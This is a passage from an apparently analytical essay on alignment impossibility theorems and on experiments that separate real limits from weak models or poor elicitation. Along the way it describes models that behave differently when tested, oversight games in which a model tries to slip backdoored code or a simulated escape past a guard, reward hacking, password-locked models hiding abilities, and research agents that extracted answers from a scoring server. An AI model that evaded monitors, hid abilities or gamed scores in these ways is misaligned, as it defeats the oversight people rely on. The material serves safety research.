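This shows that a language model can be trained to behave differently in tests, but not how often ordinary training would produce such a model. Santos-Grueiro presents it only as proof that one exists. Other work provides some evidence that awareness of testing affects results. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and co-authors in which models fine-tuned on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

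The theorem therefore applies to the claim that passing a fixed set of tests proves a model is aligned, but not to the weaker claim that passing makes alignment more likely. Santos-Grueiro agrees that tests remain informative. The theorem also doesn't cover evidence from inside the model.

### Whether a harmful reply needs a probability of zero

Training methods such as RLHF make some of a model's replies more likely and others less likely. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) calls a method support-preserving if every reply that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. It proves that if the original model has some chance of answering a prompt harmfully, a model trained this way does too. This is because the training multiplies the probability of each harmful reply by some positive factor, so the total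 probability of a harmful reply can't fall to zero.

The theorem does not limit how small the factor can be. One standard form of training multiplies a reply's probability by exp(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β sets the strength of the training, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that 1 reply in 100 is harmful and that βr is 20 lower for harmful replies than for the rest. After training, the probability of a harmful reply is about 2 in 100 billion.

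How low the rate has to be depends partly on how many people use the system. If one use in a million goes wrong and the uses are independent, the probability of at least one failure in a million uses is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent

The same calculation for other rates gives the following.

| Failure rate per use | Chance of a failure in a million uses | Chance of a failure in a billion uses |
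|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The theorem holds for every row. A developer might tolerate one rude reply in a million. Even one set of working instructions for a biological weapon would be far too many, though a rate of one in a trillion might still be acceptable. The theorem shows only that the rate is above zero, not whether it is below the threshold the developer needs.

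Requiring a probability of exactly zero also fails to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. A program that picks 100 word fragments at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 could produce any harmful text of that length, but its chance of producing a particular one is about 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰, which is too small to worry about. Conversely, many language models choose each word only from the few most likely candidates, which gives all the others a probability of exactly zero. This truncation, which Dutt and colleagues exclude from their theorem, doesn't make a model safe, because the most likely words may be the harmful ones.

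A tiny probability of a harmful reply matters more when someone is trying to bring it out. The table assumes that failures happen by chance, but an attacker can look for the prompts most likely to cause them. Großmann cites a 2023 result by Wolf and co-authors that, within their framework, a sufficiently long prompt can bring out any behaviour with non-zero probability. If that framework describes real models well, the difference between zero and one in a trillion matters. But the argument for the danger then depends on the result about prompts, whose premises would need the same scrutiny. A developer could also respond by limiting prompt length.

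Dutt and colleagues say they are not claiming that alignment is impossible or that existing systems are bound to be unsafe. They suggest that stronger assurance may require changing what a model can represent. They may be right, but their theorem would give a developer a reason to change methods only if even the smallest non-zero probability were unacceptable.

### From limits on methods to a limit on alignment

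Großmann's position is more general. The paper's second main claim is that alignment "is not solvable" even when someone has specified exactly what the system should do. It supports this with results about several kinds of safeguard:

- Verification means checking a finished system against a specification. No procedure can do this for every program and every property, and it is computationally hard even for fairly simple neural networks.
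- Monitoring means watching a system while it runs. For sufficiently powerful systems, no monitor can always decide whether an action will cause harm, and some harmful prompts look the same as harmless ones to any efficient filter.
- Training relies on examples or rewards that stand in for what people want, which leaves room for reward hacking.

Großmann concludes that nobody can generally guarantee alignment across the conditions a system will meet, but allows that narrow problems may be solvable. The paper defends using worst-case results on the grounds that a general guarantee has to cover rare and difficult cases. That defence is reasonable for a guarantee. However, a system can be aligned without anyone being able to prove it, so the lack of a general guarantee doesn't show that alignment is unachievable.

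The argument also needs to show that the separate limits are connected, because a case that defeats a verifier might not defeat a monitor. Suppose that a verifier, a monitor and safety training each miss 1 per cent of dangerous cases. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one dangerous case in a million, but if they all miss the same cases, using three is no better than using one. Theorems about the individual safeguards don't establish which of these is closer to the truth. Großmann cites experiments in which training a model against a monitor encouraged the model to hide its misbehaviour, so the failures may well be related, but these experiments are evidence about particular systems, not a proof.

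A proof that covered every alignment method would have to look more like Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing's proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that some program can do this, so it covers even programs nobody has written yet. An equivalent proof for alignment would show that anyone who could build a useful aligned system could also solve some problem known to be unsolvable.

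The results on verification concern a checker who has to judge whatever system someone hands over, but a developer can choose what to build. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever delete a file, but a programmer can easily write a useful program that has no means of deleting files. Developers could likewise deploy only systems that come with a proof of safety, although such systems might be much less capable. At present they mostly train large networks and then try to judge them, so the hardness of verification is more relevant to current practice than to alignment in general.

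Großmann considers one proposal of this kind, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, which combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Großmann replies that its guarantees would be only as good as the specification and the model, and that a sufficiently accurate model would be hard to build for an open and changing environment. This is a serious practical objection, but it concerns how well people can describe the world, and none of the theorems about verification or monitoring shows that they can't describe it well enough.

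Another possible objection is that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Großmann answers that rare failures add up over millions of uses, that a system able to copy itself could turn one failure into many, and that competition may favour systems that drift away from what people intended. The paper doesn't quantify these effects, but the table above gives an idea of what they imply. If a single failure could spread out of control and a system will have a billion uses, keeping the risk to 0.1 per cent requires a failure rate of about one in a trillion. To be 95 per cent confident of that rate from testing alone, developers would need about three trillion failure-free tests that are representative of real use. Testing is not enough for failures of this kind, so the assurance would have to come from understanding how the system works or from limiting what a single failure can do.

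## Experiments that separate a limit from a weak model or poor elicitation

Even if a theorem's premises hold for a system, something else may be causing the system's failures. In the robot hand case, it was easy to see what the flat images left out. Usually it is less obvious whether information is missing, so researchers have to find out by changing one thing at a time.

### What each explanation predicts

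If a model is too weak, its error rate should fall as the model grows, even with the same data and training method. If elicitation is poor, the error rate should fall with better training or prompting at the same model size. If information is missing, the error rate will level off above zero despite either change, until someone supplies the information. Suppose that in 10 per cent of yes-or-no cases the available information fits both answers equally well. Even a perfect model can only guess in those cases, so on average its error rate can't fall below 5 per cent.

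A computational limit does not set a fixed minimum error rate of this kind, because errors become rarer as the computing budget grows. But errors become more common as arguments get longer, so a test for obfuscated arguments should vary argument length as well as model size.

A flat error curve is often taken as a sign of a limit. To see how much it should count, suppose a researcher starts by giving a limit a probability of 20 per cent, a weak model 40 per cent and poor elicitation 40 per cent. She tests larger models and the error rate stays flat. These numbers are invented, as are the probabilities of a flat curve under each explanation:

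| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of a flat curve | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 44% |
| Weak model | 40% | 0.1 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Poor elicitation | 40% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 44% |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.36, gives the new probabilities. A weak model is now an unlikely explanation. It is still possible because an ability might appear only in models larger than any she tested. A limit and poor elicitation are still equally probable. A prompt that fails to bring out a small model's ability may also fail with a large one, so scaling alone can't distinguish these two explanations.

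### Varying the model while the supervision stays fixed

The most systematic study of how oversight changes with capability is by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent called Houdini, which tries to get past the guard. They played language models against each other in both roles and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A guard with rating G beats a Houdini with rating H with probability

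1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They expected game ratings to stay flat while models were too weak to play, then rise in a straight line as general ability increased, and level off once models had mastered the game. The results for a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. The results for four games closer to real oversight were as follows.

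| Game | Guard's task | As general ability rises | Estimated success with a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Both improve, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
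| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level | 9.4% |

The estimates account for a chain of overseers, in which each model, once checked, helps to check a stronger one. Debate has by far the highest figure, 51.7 per cent, but this is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

The curves don't show why oversight fails. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis did better because more of their flawed programs worked. Among the programs that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to fool the guard. So the guard's falling success rate is not evidence that the flaws became harder to detect.

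The estimates also assume that ratings never level off, which leaves out the effect of missing information. If a guard had no chance in one game out of ten because nothing it saw revealed the attack, it could win at most 90 per cent of games. By the formula above, that would cap its rating advantage at 382 points, however capable it was. A plateau at that level could still reflect poor elicitation, because the guards were only prompted for the role, and the same prompt might fail to bring out the skill of stronger models.

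Some comparisons between models also unintentionally change elicitation. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), five models supervised AI agents and could step in when a task was going wrong. The two best supervisors, one of them a small open-weight model, wrote about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens (word fragments) at each check. GPT-6.1 Sol, at its highest effort setting, wrote about 1,000 and did worse. A plot of these results against model size would partly measure how long each model thought. Elasky and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they could not cleanly separate the critic's advantage over the judge from broader differences in capability in their debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* avoids part of this problem by using the same debater throughout and measuring each judge's accuracy before the debate.

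Errors can increase if the overseen model improves while the overseer stays the same. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automated verifiers used in training, cites one that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a strong one. One explanation, from *Variation in Verification* (2025), is that weak models make surface mistakes that are easy to catch, such as contradicting themselves. The strong model's mistakes might be undetectable by any verifier or just missed by this one. Testing a better verifier on the same answers would help show which.

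### Curves that only look flat

A curve can also rise so slowly that it looks flat. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much a system can gain from training on a given number of human comparisons. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They proved that with M comparisons, the average gain over a system that knows nothing about quality is at most

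σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This ceiling never stops rising, but it rises very slowly. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), doubling the data from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 would increase it by less than 3 per cent. Doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, and the large model scored the choice. For the smallest reward model, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best score. A curve using log M explained 99.0 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Curves using M and √M, which grow much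 faster, fitted far worse.

None of the four curves levels off, so the comparison doesn't test whether the gain would reach a fixed ceiling. A curve approaching one might have fitted these points just as well. To claim that errors have a floor, researchers would need to fit curves with and without one, and collect data over a range where the two kinds of curve differ by more than the noise.

### Building the rival solution by hand

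Many limit results depend on a rival solution, such as a human simulator, that fits the training data as well as the intended one. Researchers can build both and compare their training losses. If the rival's loss is higher, the theorem doesn't explain the failure, because the data favour the intended solution. If the losses are the same, training might still produce one solution more often, so researchers need to train many models and count how often each appears, as Locatello's team did with its image models.

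The same idea works for test cases. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) studied monitors that read a single conversation and decide whether an assistant has revealed another customer's data. Xu drew two equally plausible values for a personal detail and tossed a coin to decide which belonged to the user. Conversations with and without a leak then look the same on average, so no such monitor can do better than chance.

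Xu used a standard bound to cover less extreme cases. A monitor's balanced accuracy, the measure used earlier for lie detectors, is at most ½ + ½TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two kinds of conversation. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If TV is 0.4, for example, even the best possible monitor would have a balanced accuracy of only 70 per cent.

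Such cases are easy to get wrong when people write them by hand. In Xu's first version, the leaked value was the larger or later of the two in 25 of the 28 pairs where that comparison made sense, so a monitor could beat chance by flagging large values. Two advanced language models had checked and approved all 40 sets of cases. Fixing the bias overturned three of Xu's findings. A proof that the cases are indistinguishable, like the one based on the coin toss, is safer than an opinion that they look alike.

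### Supplying what the theorem says is missing

If missing information causes a failure, supplying that information should make the failure go away. The researcher in the earlier example could test this next. Suppose the failure would disappear with probability 0.9 under a limit and 0.3 under each of the other explanations, since extra information can also make a task easier for a weak or badly prompted model. If it does disappear, her probability of a limit rises from 44 to about 71 per cent, and the other two fall from 11 to about 6 per cent and from 44 to about 24 per cent. This calculation assumes that her earlier result and this one are independent given the explanation.

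Xu's monitors could not tell from one conversation whether a value belonged to another customer, but they could if they saw what the assistant said when that customer's data were different. Xu varied this information separately from the instructions. Average balanced accuracy was as follows.

| Information given to the monitor | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 50.5% | 50.4% |
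| A second run with different data from the other customer | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true value (six models only) | 68.2% | 100% |

Under the rule, a monitor that saw only one conversation had to imagine the second run, which did not help. The imagined run matched the real one 1.2 per cent of the time, well below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Supplying the real second run without a rule raised accuracy by only 15 points, because the monitors also needed to be told how to use it. A test that supplies information should therefore use the best elicitation available, or it may understate how much the missing information matters.

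In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on models of different sizes. They trained the models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. The simplest reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly encouraged refusals. A second reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check for visual evidence. The figures are the shares of answers that a much larger model classified as reward hacking.

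| Model size (parameters) | Form only | With reference answer | With keyword check for visual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

With the simplest reward, the rate more than halved between 2 and 8 billion parameters, so the model's weakness probably explains part of the failure. The rate then barely changed when the model became four times larger, which is consistent with a floor of about 18 per cent. But a plateau based on two of four sizes, all from one family of models, is weak evidence of a floor. Adding the reference answer lowered the rate at every size, which is consistent with the reward having lacked information. But it also weakened the incentive to refuse, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the added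 information.

The third reward contained more information but did worse than the second at every size, probably because a model could pass the keyword check by naming objects without using the image properly. In a separate test on charts, where another model judged the visual evidence, adding it lowered the rate from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. So an attempt to supply missing information may fail because of how the information was supplied, even if its absence was the original problem.

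### Running a control where success is possible

A failure is weak evidence of a limit if the same experiment would also have failed on a task that the model can certainly do. Testing the model on such a task is the main way to detect poor elicitation. Xu's control used leaks that anyone could spot, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. TV is 1 for these leaks, and a 20-line program caught every one without a false alarm, but nine language models averaged 60.9 per cent. Telling seven of them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent. The same advice made no difference where the two kinds of conversation were indistinguishable, as the bound requires.

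*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers know the ability is there, so any failure to recover it without the password is a failure of elicitation. Training on a few good demonstrations often recovered it. Reinforcement learning often did too, but less reliably. If a method can't recover hidden abilities in these models, its failure to find an ability in another model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. The results may not carry over to models that nobody trained to hide an ability.

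In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, much as future systems might learn from people less able than themselves. The control is the same strong model trained on correct labels. Researchers report the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (control's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the control 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered 0.5 of the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students with weak teachers and those trained on correct labels. That gap may not be a limit set by the teacher. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that in a simplified mathematical model, a student's error can fall at the best possible rate as data increase, even when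 its teacher's error does not fall at all.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, shows how much of such a gap can come from elicitation. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods for predicting which chat replies people prefer, and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked on the same problem for five days and recovered 0.97. The student and teacher models stayed the same throughout, so better methods closed most of the gap.

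The result doesn't quite show that weak labels were enough. The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and they found ways to extract information about the correct answers from the scores. They also kept the luckiest of many training runs. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding. The better one worked on both, but the other failed on coding.

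They also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but it improved performance by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected an elicitation failure rather than a fundamental limit, because they had tried only one simple way of getting the model to state its preferences. The results with the small models make this plausible, but only further attempts could confirm it. If several good methods failed on the large model but worked on a control, the case for a limit would be much stronger.

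### When a theorem makes a limit more likely

A theorem can reasonably change an investigation's starting probabilities, but only in proportion to how likely the observed failure is to be the kind the theorem describes. Suppose a researcher thinks failures of a certain kind have a 50 per cent chance of being permanent, then reads a proof that they always are. If her system's failure has a 60 per cent chance of being that kind, the probability that it is permanent for this reason rises from 30 to 60 per cent. If it has only a 2 per cent chance, the probability rises from 1 to 2 per cent.

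The total number of errors often doesn't reveal the kind of failure, but their pattern may. Suppose two reporters each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and people are wrong about 200 of them. A weak reporter that makes mistakes at random 20 per cent of the time gets about 160 wrong among the 800 questions people get right, and about 40 wrong among the other 200. A perfect human simulator is wrong on the same 200 questions as people. Both reporters have an error rate of 20 per cent, but only the simulator's pattern fits the counterexamples to ELK proposals.

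In Xu's experiment, monitors scored 50 per cent when the evidence was useless, which the bound fully explains. They scored only 60.9 per cent when the evidence was conclusive, even though the bound allows 100. Averaging the two kinds of case would have made the theorem seem to explain far more failures than it does.

Agreement with a predicted curve can mislead in a similar way. The proof by Aouad and colleagues assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about the quality of any other answer. They tested their reward models on new answers to new prompts, where that assumption, taken literally, would rule out any gain. They treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts, which makes the model more realistic but doesn't explain how strong that effect is. The good fit is evidence that gains grow slowly with data, but much weaker evidence that they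 do so for the reason given in the proof.
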